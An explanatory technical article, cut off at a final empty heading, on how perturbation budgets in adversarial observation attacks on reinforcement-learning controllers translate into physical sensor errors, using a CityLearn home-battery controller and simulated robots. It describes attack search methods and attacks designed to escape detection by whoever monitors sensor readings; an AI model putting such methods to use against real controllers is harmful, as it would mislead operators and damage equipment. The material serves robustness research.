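# Perturbation budgets and physical plausibility in adversarial attacks on control policies

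## What is an attack on a controller's observations, and what does its budget limit?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, trained to choose actions based on measurements. Researchers have tried such controllers on robots, vehicles, heating systems and power grids. Like image classifiers, these networks can react strongly to small, well-chosen changes in their inputs. An observation attack exploits this by altering the measurements before they reach the controller, which then acts on the false values. The problem would be trivial if the attacker could substitute any value, so researchers cap the size of the alteration, and this cap is called the attack's budget.

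In a house with solar panels and a battery, a controller reads the outdoor temperature, the household's electrical load, the price of electricity and some other values once an hour, then sets how much to charge or discharge the battery. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) attacks such a controller in CityLearn, a simulator that replays recorded weather and electricity data from Californian homes. The controller reads 31 numbers an hour, including forecasts 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead and the battery's state of charge.

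These terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The list of 31 numbers is an observation, and each entry is a feature. The control policy, or policy, is the function that turns an observation into an action. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024) describes the battery system at length. In that system, an action of 0.25 charges the battery by a quarter of its capacity over the next hour, and an action of −0.10 discharges a tenth. After each action, the simulator returns a reward, a number that scores the hour. By default, the reward is the negative of the amount of electricity the house drew from the grid. An episode is one run through the recorded data, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode.

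### The reading and the state

An observation attack changes the policy's input without directly changing the physical system. Suppose the household is using 2 kW and an attacker makes the meter report 2.3 kW. The house still uses 2 kW. If somebody instead switched on a small heater that raised the reading to 2.3 kW, the load really would be higher and a good policy should respond to it. The attack leaves the physical state unchanged only during that hour. If the false reading leads the policy to empty the battery too early, the battery really is emptier an hour later.

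Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied attackers who can influence a victim's observations only by acting in the world. In their simulated robot contests, the attacker controlled the body of the victim's opponent. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal opponent. Every observation the runner received was true, so a budget on false readings would not have constrained this attack.

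### What the norm allows

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of amounts, to the true observation x, so the policy reads x + δ. A norm reduces δ to a single number, and the budget ε is the largest value that number may take. The literature on policies mostly uses two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

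For example, suppose there are two features, temperature and load, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.03. The perturbation (0.03, 0.03) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, which is within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, but its ℓ2 norm is about 0.042, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of the same size. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move both features equally by only about 0.021 each, or move the temperature by the full 0.03 and leave the load unchanged. Under the ℓ∞ budget, every feature can move by the full ε at once. For the battery controller, that means 31 readings can each shift by 0.03 in the same hour, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.167.

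That freedom matters because small shifts add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the attacker pushes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with n. A policy that plays video games from the screen may take in 28,224 numbers and the battery policy takes in 31, so, other things equal, the battery's attacker needs a much larger ε for the same effect. (Other things are seldom equal. Networks with more inputs tend to put a smaller weight on each.)

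*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) introduced test-time attacks of this type on trained policies and compared ℓ∞ and ℓ2 with a third norm, ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. To make the norms comparable, it set the budgets at ε under ℓ∞, ε√d under ℓ2 and εd under ℓ1, where d is the number of features. At equal ε, the ℓ1 attacks did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a great deal. With the same scaling and ε = 0.03, the ℓ1 budget for the battery controller is 0.93, enough to move a single reading across nearly its whole range. Two papers that both report ε = 0.03 can therefore have tested very different attackers if they used different norms.

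Terminology also varies. Broda-Milian's thesis includes the share of observations attacked and the choice of features in the "adversarial budget", and describes the L1 distance as the number of features changed, which most authors call ℓ0. More often, "budget" means only ε, in a stated norm and units. This limits the size of the change at any one time step, but not how often the attacker changes observations or how one altered reading relates to the next.

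### The state-adversarial decision process

Later work builds on the mathematical formulation of the attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that weights earlier rewards more heavily than later ones. The state-adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of readings the attacker may substitute when the true state is s.

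At each step, the environment is in a state s, and the attacker picks a reading ν(s) from B(s). The policy chooses an action a using only ν(s). The environment then moves to its next state with probabilities p(·|s, a). Both these probabilities and the reward depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and that the attacker follows the same rule throughout.

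Every fixed policy has a worst-case attacker, and a standard iterative calculation converges on the policy's value against that attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under attack, the defender sometimes has no policy that is best in every state, and that a randomised policy can outperform every deterministic one. In their three-state example, an attacker who misreports the state reduces the normally optimal policy to zero reward. A policy that acts at random earns the same reward with or without the attack because it ignores its readings.

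They also proved that the value lost to the worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest change that any reading in B(s) can make to the policy's action probabilities. This bound is reassuring only to the extent that B(s) contains the readings a real attacker would send.

Zhang and colleagues describe B(s) as usually a task-specific set of neighbouring states, such as those within a bounded sensor error. For the battery, that would suggest one tolerance for the thermometer, another for the electricity meter, and perhaps none for the clock. Their experiments instead use an ℓ∞ ball, which contains every reading within ε of the true one on each feature. For the simulated robots, they measure ε on rescaled states. It varies between tasks, from 0.05 for a two-legged walker to 1.5 for a reaching arm, but within a task a joint's angle and its velocity get the same ε. This choice is reasonable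 for comparing training methods, which was the purpose of the experiments, but weaker for judging whether a particular sensor could plausibly have produced the altered values.

### Searching the allowed set

Most perturbations inside a ball do little harm, so an attacker has to find the ones that do. On a simulated hopping robot, Zhang and colleagues' standard policy averaged a reward of 3,168 per episode without an attack. It averaged 2,915 when they perturbed its readings at random with ε = 0.075, a difference well within the spread between episodes. Their strongest attack, with the same budget, reduced the average to 734.

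Attackers usually find the perturbation with projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established this method as a standard test for image classifiers. The search starts at the true observation or at a random point near it. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets worse. Huang and colleagues used one that rises as the policy turns away from the action it would otherwise have ranked highest. The gradient of the loss shows which direction of change in each feature would raise the loss. The search repeatedly moves every feature a small step in that direction and, if the result is no longer allowed, projects it back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ ball, projection means clipping each feature. With ε = 0.03, a feature that has drifted 0.034 from its true value is moved back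 to a distance of 0.03, and features within the limit stay unchanged. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full size ε. Projected gradient descent also works with any other set that has a workable projection, including one that encodes physical limits.

The search can stop at a local peak and miss a worse perturbation elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that it seldom misses by much, at least for image classifiers. With policies, even a perturbation that greatly increases the loss may do little harm, because the loss scores one action while harm accumulates over an episode. When Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked the battery controller without aiming at any particular action, they changed its choice for nearly every observation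 but affected electricity consumption relatively little, because a slightly wrong charging rate does little harm.

The harm therefore needs its own measure, adversarial regret, which is a controller's score without the attacker minus its score with the attacker, under the same conditions. For the hopping robot above, it is 3,168 − 734 = 2,434. In CityLearn, lower scores are better, so regret is the increase in the score under attack. Each score is a quantity such as grid electricity consumption, divided by its value for the same buildings with no battery and no controller. In a hypothetical case where an attack raises consumption from 0.8 to 1.1 times that baseline, the regret is 0.3, and the buildings would have used less grid electricity with no battery.

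How well the search goes depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the policy's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. Black-box attackers lack these, but they differ in what they can use instead. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an attacker who can submit inputs and see the outputs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attacker trains a separate policy on the same game and reuses the perturbations that work against it. These still did significant harm in most games, though less than white-box ones. The attacker in the battery study fits a stand-in network to a log of past observations and actions, and needs larger distortions for a similar effect. The two labels describe only what the attacker knows; all the attackers of observations in these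 papers can overwrite what the policy reads.

A successful search for an attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the attack it found, but a better search might find something worse. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Broda-Milian and colleagues treat white-box results as an upper limit on the risk, which is sensible for planning, though the results don't strictly establish that limit.

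### Where the small norm came from

The practice of bounding perturbations by a small norm comes from image classification, where early papers gave reasons for the bound based on the images being used. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the image file to store. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range. Their best-known example used a bound of ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network's own rescaling. For a set of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25 because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits easily. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose their allowed set of image perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity".

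Huang and colleagues brought the convention to policies that play from the screen, where it still made sense. An ε of 0.001, on brightness values from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more, and in 8-bit form the altered screen was identical to the original. (By the same token, a policy fed by an 8-bit camera would never have received that perturbation.)

Even for images, the norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change in any ℓp norm (such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). They also looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

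For images, a small perturbation norm stands in for a change people can't see, but it loses that meaning for a list of sensor values because there is no picture to look at. Work on tabular data, meaning rows of unlike quantities, ran into this problem early. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) observe that such features "are not interchangeable like pixels". A bank's reviewer will check a loan applicant's income carefully and the number of pets hardly at all, so they weight each change by how closely an expert would look at that feature. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) stresses that the features describe tangible things, such as a salary, so an altered row may be invalid as well as odd. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) still find no intuitive measure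 of similarity for such data, and show that norm-based attacks produce records visibly outside the original distribution. These papers concern classifiers, often with categories mixed in among the numbers. A battery controller's inputs are tidier, but they also lack a common scale, since some are in degrees and others in kilowatts.

Whoever monitors a controller sees a stream of readings, so the frequency of each reading can also reveal an attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. A system starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. The victim acts once, for a reward that depends on both the starting state and the action, and earns 1 on average without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected reward to 0, but state 1 is then reported two thirds of the time, and anyone who keeps count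 will notice. An attacker who always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2 leaves the frequencies unchanged and still cuts the expected reward to 1/6. Both attackers lie by reporting one state as the other, so their false reports are the same size and a budget on each reading cannot distinguish them.

There are still reasons to keep the ε-ball. It requires no knowledge of the plant, projecting onto it takes little computation, and it lets researchers compare methods. One part of the original reasoning, about precision, also applies to sensors. Every instrument has a resolution and an error, and a change smaller than these can't be distinguished from them. But this argument gives a separate tolerance for each instrument, in that instrument's units. A single ε of 0.03 across rescaled features has no physical size until one knows what range of degrees or kilowatts the rescaling mapped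 onto the interval from 0 to 1.

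## How large a physical change does a normalised budget allow?

Neural networks train poorly when one input runs into the hundreds and another never exceeds 1, so most learned controllers put their features on a common scale before passing them to the policy. Researchers tend to measure attacks on that scale too. Converting each feature back to its original units shows how much an attacker may change a thermometer or electricity meter reading.

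### The conversion

Min-max normalisation maps a feature's stated minimum to 0 and its stated maximum to 1, so a reading x becomes

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

If the attacker adds δ′ to x′, the policy reads what it would have read if the sensor had reported x + δ′ × (max − min). The minimum drops out because it shifts the true and the false reading equally. Since δ′ can be at most ε in either direction,

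largest physical change = ε × (max − min)

Standardisation subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ. The mean drops out in the same way, which leaves

largest physical change = ε × σ

Suppose a thermometer has recorded temperatures from −5 to 35 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. A budget of ε = 0.03 allows an error of 1.2 °C under min-max normalisation and 0.24 °C under standardisation. These differ by a factor of 5, which is the range divided by the standard deviation. This factor depends on the shape of the data, so no single number converts one kind of budget into the other for every feature. It is √12, or about 3.5, for a feature spread evenly over its range, and about 7.5 for several thousand independent readings from a bell curve. It can be higher still for a household's electrical load, which is low most of the time with occasional tall peaks. A min-max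 budget of 0.03 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.1 standard deviations for the evenly spread feature and 0.23 for the bell-shaped one.

The formulas can also convert a physical tolerance into a normalised budget. If the thermometer is accurate to ±0.5 °C and its range is 40 °C, that tolerance corresponds to a min-max budget of 0.5 / 40 = 0.0125.

An ℓ∞ ball has the same width along every feature in normalised units, but converting it to physical units gives a box with a different width for each sensor. The normaliser's limits determine those widths, and whoever chose the limits was probably not thinking about attacks.

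### The battery controller's budget in degrees and kilowatt-hours

Broda-Milian's experiments with the CityLearn battery controller use one house, building 6 in the second phase of a 2022 CityLearn challenge. Each episode covers a year, so the policy receives 8,760 hourly readings of each feature.

Six of the 31 features encode the time. Another 20 come from five quantities, each with a current value and three forecasts: outdoor temperature, relative humidity, diffuse solar irradiance (light scattered by the sky), direct solar irradiance (light straight from the sun) and the electricity price. The other five are:

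- the carbon intensity of grid electricity, meaning the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour
- the non-shiftable load, which is the electricity use that the controller can't move to another hour
- the output of the solar panels
- the battery's state of charge
- net electricity consumption, which combines the load, the solar output and the battery's charging or discharging.

CityLearn normalises these with the min-max method. Broda-Milian converts four values of ε into physical units, and the table gives most of the results. Its last column is the range these figures imply.

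| Feature | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature (°C) | 0.27 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.86 | 26.6 |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 90 |
| Diffuse irradiance (W/m²) | 10.2 | 30.5 | 50.9 | 71.2 | 1,017 |
| Direct irradiance (W/m²) | 9.53 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 66.7 | 953 |
| Non-shiftable load (kWh) | 0.068 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
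| Electricity price ($/kWh) | 0.0033 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| Battery charge (percentage points) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
| Solar generation (kWh) | 8.8 | 26.4 | 44.0 | 61.6 | 880 |
| Net electricity consumption (kWh) | 9.0 | 26.9 | 44.8 | 62.7 | 896 |

The ranges are a useful check. For temperature, 0.8 / 0.03 gives about 26.7 °C and 1.86 / 0.07 gives about 26.6 °C, which agree within rounding. A difference of under 27 °C between the coldest and hottest hours of the year is believable for a mild part of California. Battery charge spans 100 points by definition, and a peak load of about 7 kWh in an hour is reasonable for a house.

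For these features, ε = 0.03 is a modest change. An error of 0.8 °C is about what one might expect from a cheap outdoor thermometer, and 0.2 kWh over an hour equals an extra 200 W of appliances running for that hour. Whether such an error would be noticeable also depends on how much the reading normally changes from one hour to the next. The forecasts have nearly the same ranges as the current values, so the attacker can shift each by about the same amount.

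The 0.8 °C depends on the climate as much as on the attack. If someone installed the same kind of controller in a city where temperatures run from −25 to 35 °C and reset the normalisation limits to match, ε = 0.03 would allow 1.8 °C, even if the thermometer were the same model with the same error.

The implied range for diffuse irradiance, 1,017 W/m², looks oddly wide. It is wider than the range for direct light, although full midday sun delivers about 1,000 W/m² in total and scattered light seldom supplies more than half of that. A few extreme readings may have set the limit, or the column may hold something other than diffuse light. In either case, the attacker's 30.5 W/m² is 3% of the stated range, but it may be more than 3% of the feature's true variation.

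The conversion formula doesn't work for the six time features because CityLearn encodes them with sines and cosines, which are nonlinear. Suppose the hour appears as a sine and a cosine that each run from −1 to 1 before rescaling. A budget of 0.03 on the rescaled values then allows a change of 0.06 in each. If the pair must still represent a real time of day, the attacker can move the clock by up to about 14 minutes at midnight and about 19 minutes at 3 a.m. Even shifts this small would look strange in the inputs of a controller that acts once an hour, on the hour. The constrained attack by Broda-Milian and colleagues sets ε = 0 for the time features.

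### Two features with the wrong scale

The last two rows of the table are hard to believe. A house whose load peaks at about 7 kWh in an hour does not have solar panels that produce 880 kWh in an hour.

Broda-Milian noticed the problem and traced it to CityLearn's normalisation. A feature with correct limits should reach 1 at its highest value, but normalised solar generation never exceeds 0.004. The real maximum is therefore about 0.004 × 880 = 3.5 kWh, which is sensible for a house. A budget of ε = 0.03 allows a change of 26.4 kWh, or 7.5 times the feature's whole observed range.

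The thesis mistakenly prints this ratio as 75%. Dividing 0.03 by 0.004 gives 7.5, or 750%, though because the 0.004 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6.7 to 8.6. The error matters because a change of 75% of the range could still leave a plausible reading on some afternoons, while a change of 750% can't. Even the smallest budget in the table, ε = 0.01, allows a change of 2.5 times the observed range.

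With ε = 0.03, an attacker could make the panels appear to produce almost 30 kWh in an hour or, without further limits, a negative amount. The constrained attack keeps every normalised value between 0 and 1, which rules out negative readings but not the 30 kWh, because a value of 1 for this feature stands for 880 kWh.

The thesis doesn't explain why the limit is so high, but the cause may be a mix-up of units. If the data file lists the output per kilowatt of installed panels, with a maximum of 880 watt-hours, then a 4 kW array would peak at 3,520 watt-hours, or 3.5 kWh. That matches the observed maximum, and forgetting to convert the units would give a limit of 880.

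The same error affects net electricity consumption, which includes solar output. Its implied range of 896 kWh is the sum of 880 kWh for solar, 6.8 kWh for the load and about 9 kWh presumably for the battery. The observed normalised values span only about 0.016, or about 14 kWh. A budget of 0.03 allows a change of 26.9 kWh, nearly twice that spread.

One fix is to multiply ε by the normalised feature's actual spread. For net consumption, this gives 0.03 × 0.016 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, the value the constrained attack uses. This budget allows a change of about 0.43 kWh. For solar generation, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.11 kWh. Broda-Milian suggests this value but finally sets the solar budget to zero.

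A bad scale also affects the policy, because a feature that stays between 0 and 0.004 is an almost constant input to the network. Broda-Milian used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to estimate how much each feature contributes to the policy's actions. Solar generation had very little influence, which the thesis attributes to the normalisation. But this result reflects only the feature's natural variation. An attacker with a uniform ε of 0.03 can push the input far outside its training range, where the network's response is unknown.

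This kind of error is easy to miss in normalised units, because the perturbation is 0.03 for both solar generation and temperature, and a plot of the changes shows both in the same colour. A simple way to find it is to run the controller without an attack, record the normalised values, and check which features never come close to 0 or 1.

### Other ways a normaliser can distort ε

**Outliers.** Min-max limits depend on the two most extreme readings. If the load meter in the CityLearn house had glitched once in 8,760 hourly readings and recorded 68 kWh, the range would be ten times as wide, and ε = 0.03 would allow a change of 2 kWh instead of 0.2 kWh. Standardisation is less sensitive to outliers. If the load had a mean of 1 kWh and a standard deviation of 1 kWh, the same glitch would raise the standard deviation to about 1.23 kWh, and the allowed change would grow by 23%. The designer can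 also set the limits at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles, but then about 2% of unperturbed readings fall outside the interval from 0 to 1, and the designer has to decide how to handle them.

**Near-constant features.** When a feature is scaled by its spread in the data and that spread is small, the budget may allow only a negligible physical change. For example, if a cold store's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.02 °C, ε = 0.1 under standardisation allows a change of 0.002 °C, which most thermometers can't display. An ordinary sensor fault of 0.5 °C would be 25 standard deviations, so testing the controller at ε = 0.1 would reveal almost nothing about how it copes with a faulty thermometer. If the feature never changes, its standard deviation is zero, and software typically adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves the attacker practically no physical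 allowance. CityLearn's solar generation is also nearly constant in normalised units, but this is because its range is inflated, which makes the physical allowance enormous. Low normalised variance alone doesn't tell you whether the budget is too small or too large.

**Running statistics.** Many training programs normalise observations using a running mean and standard deviation, which they update with each new observation, so the physical size of ε changes during training. A heating controller that starts learning in January might see a standard deviation of 3 °C that month and 6 °C by the end of the year. With ε fixed at 0.1, the largest change the attacker can make to a reading doubles from 0.3 °C to 0.6 °C. If the statistics keep updating during the test, they can also include the false readings, so the attack changes the physical size of its own budget. Freezing the statistics before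 the test prevents this, and publishing them with the results lets readers convert ε to physical units.

The statistics can also depend on the policy. A fast-moving robot produces a wider spread of velocities than a slow one, and a battery that a policy rarely uses has a nearly constant state of charge. If each policy has its own running statistics, the same ε can therefore allow a larger physical perturbation against the more active policy. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in one set of experiments by taking the standard deviations from a single baseline policy, run without an attacker.

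Software often clips normalised values to fixed limits, and an attack's effect depends on whether it comes before or after the clipping. Suppose the limit is 10 standard deviations and the true reading is 12. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 before clipping, the resulting 10.5 is clipped to 10, which the policy would have received without the attack. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 after clipping, the policy receives 8.5, which is 3.5 below the true reading. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 also makes the budget one-sided at the ends, so an attacker can make a full battery look 3 percentage points emptier but not fuller.

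Finally, the attack software may exceed its budget. In one day of an attack limited to 0.07, Broda-Milian found two hours in which the measured change appeared to exceed that limit. Subtracting the true readings from the altered ones, in physical units, would reveal both this kind of error and the scaling errors above.

### Budgets for simulated robots

Much of the research on robust policies uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy controls the joints of a simple robot. On normalised states, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for Walker2d (a two-legged robot), 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.2 for Ant (a four-legged robot), 0.3 for InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) and 1.5 for Reacher (a reaching arm).

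Min-max normalisation scales values to between 0 and 1, so an ε of 1.5 would exceed the whole interval and makes sense only with a different scaler. Zhang and colleagues state that they divided by standard deviations for the policies trained with DDPG, which include the Reacher one. For those trained with PPO, they report clipping the states to between −10 and 10, which suggests standardisation as well, because such limits would not affect values between 0 and 1.

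If a feature is normally distributed, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can move a median reading to about the 52nd percentile. With ε = 0.3 the attacker can move it to the 62nd percentile, and with ε = 1.5 to the 93rd. The walker's attacker can therefore change a typical reading only very slightly, while the arm's attacker can make it look like one of the arm's more extreme readings.

Neither of the unprotected DDPG policies that Zhang and colleagues tested held up at its own budget. Under the strongest attack, the arm's average reward fell from −4.4 to −27.9, and the walker's fell from 1,870 to 790. These results do not show that the arm is thirty times as robust as the walker. Even within one task, a comparison of policies is fair only if they all face the same range of perturbations in physical units.

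Converting these budgets into radians or metres per second requires the standard deviation of each feature, but the paper's results tables list only ε. If the hopper's forward speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, ε = 0.075 allows an error of about 0.04 m/s. If the standard deviation is 2 m/s, it allows 0.15 m/s. A robotics engineer who knows how accurate the speed sensor is could tell which of these errors is realistic, but could not judge 0.075 alone. Bare numbers are also hard to proofread. An appendix table in the same paper gives the hopper's budget as 0.05 but repeats attack results that the main table lists under 0.075, and neither value looks wrong.

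### Budgets in raw coordinates

The alternative is to apply ε before the normaliser, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does. Its budgets are therefore specific to each environment: 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for three tasks with simulated cars and drones; 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for a fourth, in which a drone flies in a circle; and 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 for MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

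The advantage of a raw budget is that it allows the same physical change whatever normaliser the policy uses. Two teams could train policies with different scalers, test both at a raw ε of 0.1, and know that both faced the same limit on false readings. Running statistics and outliers in the training data would not affect that limit.

A single raw ε applies the same numerical limit to quantities with different units. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could mean 10 cm for a position, 0.1 m/s for a speed and almost 6 degrees for an angle in radians, and there is no reason to expect errors of these sizes to be equally likely. A raw budget can also be very large relative to the normal variation in the policy's inputs. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, a raw change of 0.1 is ten standard deviations.

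A "raw" ε is in the units of the observations the controller receives, which may not be physical units because some simulators rescale sensor readings first. For a distance sensor with a range of 50 m, a raw ε of 0.005 is 5 mm if the simulator reports metres, but 25 cm if it reports distance as a fraction of the range.

Fan and colleagues attacked a physical robot whose policy takes 130 inputs in mixed units. Two are measurements, the forward speed and the yaw rate (how fast the robot turns). The other 128 come from a neural network that compresses the camera image. An ε of 0.1, applied to all 130 inputs, sent the robot off its track in most runs. The experiment's safety limits are 0.36 m/s for speed and 0.85 rad/s for yaw rate. If the policy receives both quantities in those units, the attacker can change the speed reading by up to 28% of its limit and the yaw rate reading by up to 12%.

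The other 128 numbers have no physical unit, so it's hard to say what a change of 0.1 in each would look like. The result may not correspond to any image the camera could take. Fan and colleagues say they assume an attacker inside the perception software and did not try to fool the camera itself. That is a reasonable threat to study, but their ε can't be converted into a physical quantity such as the size of a sticker on the track.

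Researchers also sometimes choose ε for its effect, as the drone budgets show. Fan and colleagues report the circling drone at smaller values because the total safety cost rises with the budget in that range. At larger values, most flights ended early, which left less time for violations to add up. This is a fair way to present an experiment, but the lower ε reflects how easily that drone fails and is not evidence that its sensors are more accurate.

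### Why equal values of ε aren't comparable

Attacks on video games avoid most of these problems. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, test policies on several games with budgets from 1/255 to 20/255. Every pixel in every game has the same 256 levels of brightness, so a budget of 5/255 always allows a change of up to five levels, although that change may be more noticeable in some games than in others.

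Nie and colleagues also test four simple control tasks, all with ε from 0 to 0.2. The physical size of these perturbations depends heavily on the scaler. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Its position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity from −0.07 to 0.07 in the simulator's own units. If ε = 0.2 applied directly to these numbers, it would be 11% of the position range but 143% of the velocity range, so the attacker could report a car at full speed in one direction as moving at full speed in the other. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart, and an episode ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees. An unscaled ε of 0.2 radians is 11.5 degrees, enough to make a nearly upright pole look as if it is about to fall. If ε = 0.2 applied to standardised values instead, both attacks would be much milder, at a fifth of a standard deviation,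 but a plot of reward against ε would not show which scale was used.

Two results at the same ε may differ in the scaler, the limits or standard deviations it uses, the units of the raw data, and where clipping happens. Even with all of these held fixed, the same physical error matters more in some tasks than in others. A 0.8 °C error in outdoor temperature is a nuisance for a battery controller but could be serious for a controller that protects an orchard from frost. Stating each feature's budget in its own units removes the first set of differences, but not the difference between tasks.

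The problem extends to mathematical guarantees of robustness. Nie and colleagues define a policy's robust radius in a given state as the size of the largest ℓ∞ ball around that state in which the policy's decision doesn't change. They design the network so that its scores for the possible actions change by no more than the input does, in the ℓ∞ norm. The radius is then at least half the gap between the best and second-best scores, which is easy to compute. The guarantee covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, but the radius is in the same units as ε.

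If the CityLearn controller had such a guarantee, with a radius of 0.03 and the faulty limits left in place, a temperature error of 0.8 °C would not change the policy's action in any state where the guarantee held, as intended. Neither would a solar error of 26.4 kWh. The panels never produce more than about 3.5 kWh, so no genuine solar reading could change the action in those states. Nor could any genuine reading of net consumption, whose full normalised range of 0.016 is smaller than the radius. The policy would therefore meet part of its guarantee by not responding to two of the readings it most needs to decide when to charge a battery.

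## Why does unequal variability make some perturbations detectable?

Even if every normalisation limit is correct, so that ε = 0.03 is 3% of each sensor's range, a perturbation of that size is easier to detect on sensors whose readings usually change little from hour to hour. In the CityLearn data, the outdoor temperature changes by about 0.7 °C in an average hour, so an error of 0.8 °C that comes and goes is larger than the usual change. The battery's charge changes by about 8 percentage points in an average hour, so an error of 3 points can easily pass as normal variation.

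### Rescaling doesn't equalise speed

A feature's step change is the absolute difference between its values at two successive time steps. Broda-Milian averaged the normalised step changes over a year with no attack. The mean was 0.026 for temperature, 0.049 for relative humidity, 0.07 for direct solar irradiance and 0.082 for the battery's charge. All four features were normalised with the same min-max formula, yet the battery's charge changes about three times as much per step as the temperature. The standard errors of these means are all below 0.0015, so chance can't explain the difference.

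Neither min-max normalisation nor standardisation depends on the order of the readings. Shuffling the year's temperatures at random would leave each temperature's normalised value the same, but would raise the mean step change from 0.026 to somewhere between 0.15 (for a bell-shaped distribution) and 0.33 (for a uniform one).

For a standardised feature, the typical step depends on the correlation ρ between successive readings. The root-mean-square step, in standard deviations, is

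√(2(1 − ρ))

A slow feature with ρ = 0.99 typically moves by 0.14 standard deviations per time step, and a faster one with ρ = 0.5 moves by a full standard deviation. A budget of ε = 0.1 is therefore about 70% of the first feature's usual step and 10% of the second's.

### What a perturbation adds to a step

Anyone watching the altered readings sees a change from one hour to the next of

(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)

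which is the true change plus the difference between two perturbations. Each perturbation lies between −ε and ε, so their difference can reach 2ε. This happens when the attacker pushes a reading fully down in one hour and fully up in the next. If the attacker pushes it equally far in the same direction both times, the perturbations cancel and the step looks normal. A thermometer that reads 0.8 °C too high all year has exactly the same step changes as a correct one.

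A simple model shows how much the mean step should rise. Let d be the size of the true change, and suppose the attacker picks +ε or −ε at random each hour. Half the time, the two perturbations are equal and the observed step is d. A quarter of the time it is d + 2ε, and a quarter of the time it is the absolute value of d − 2ε. The average of these last two is whichever of d and 2ε is larger, so

expected step change = ½d + ½ max(d, 2ε)

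If the size of a feature's true change per step, d, is always more than 2ε, the attack lengthens some steps and shortens others by the same amount, so the mean step size doesn't rise. If d is less than 2ε, a push against the true change reverses its apparent direction, and the mean step size is multiplied by ½ + ε/d. A feature that never moves appears to move by ε per step on average.

For temperature, d = 0.026 and 2ε = 0.06. The model predicts a mean step of 0.013 + 0.03 = 0.043, which is 1.65 times the natural step. Broda-Milian measured a ratio of 1.49.

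The absolute value matters because the signed changes over a year add up to the last reading minus the first. The attack can therefore shift their average by at most 2ε/8,759, which is far too little to notice.

Broda-Milian suggests keeping ε similar to the natural variation between readings, so that the perturbation is hard to distinguish from noise. In the model, however, an ε equal to the natural step still raises the mean step by half.

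### The constrained attack on the battery controller

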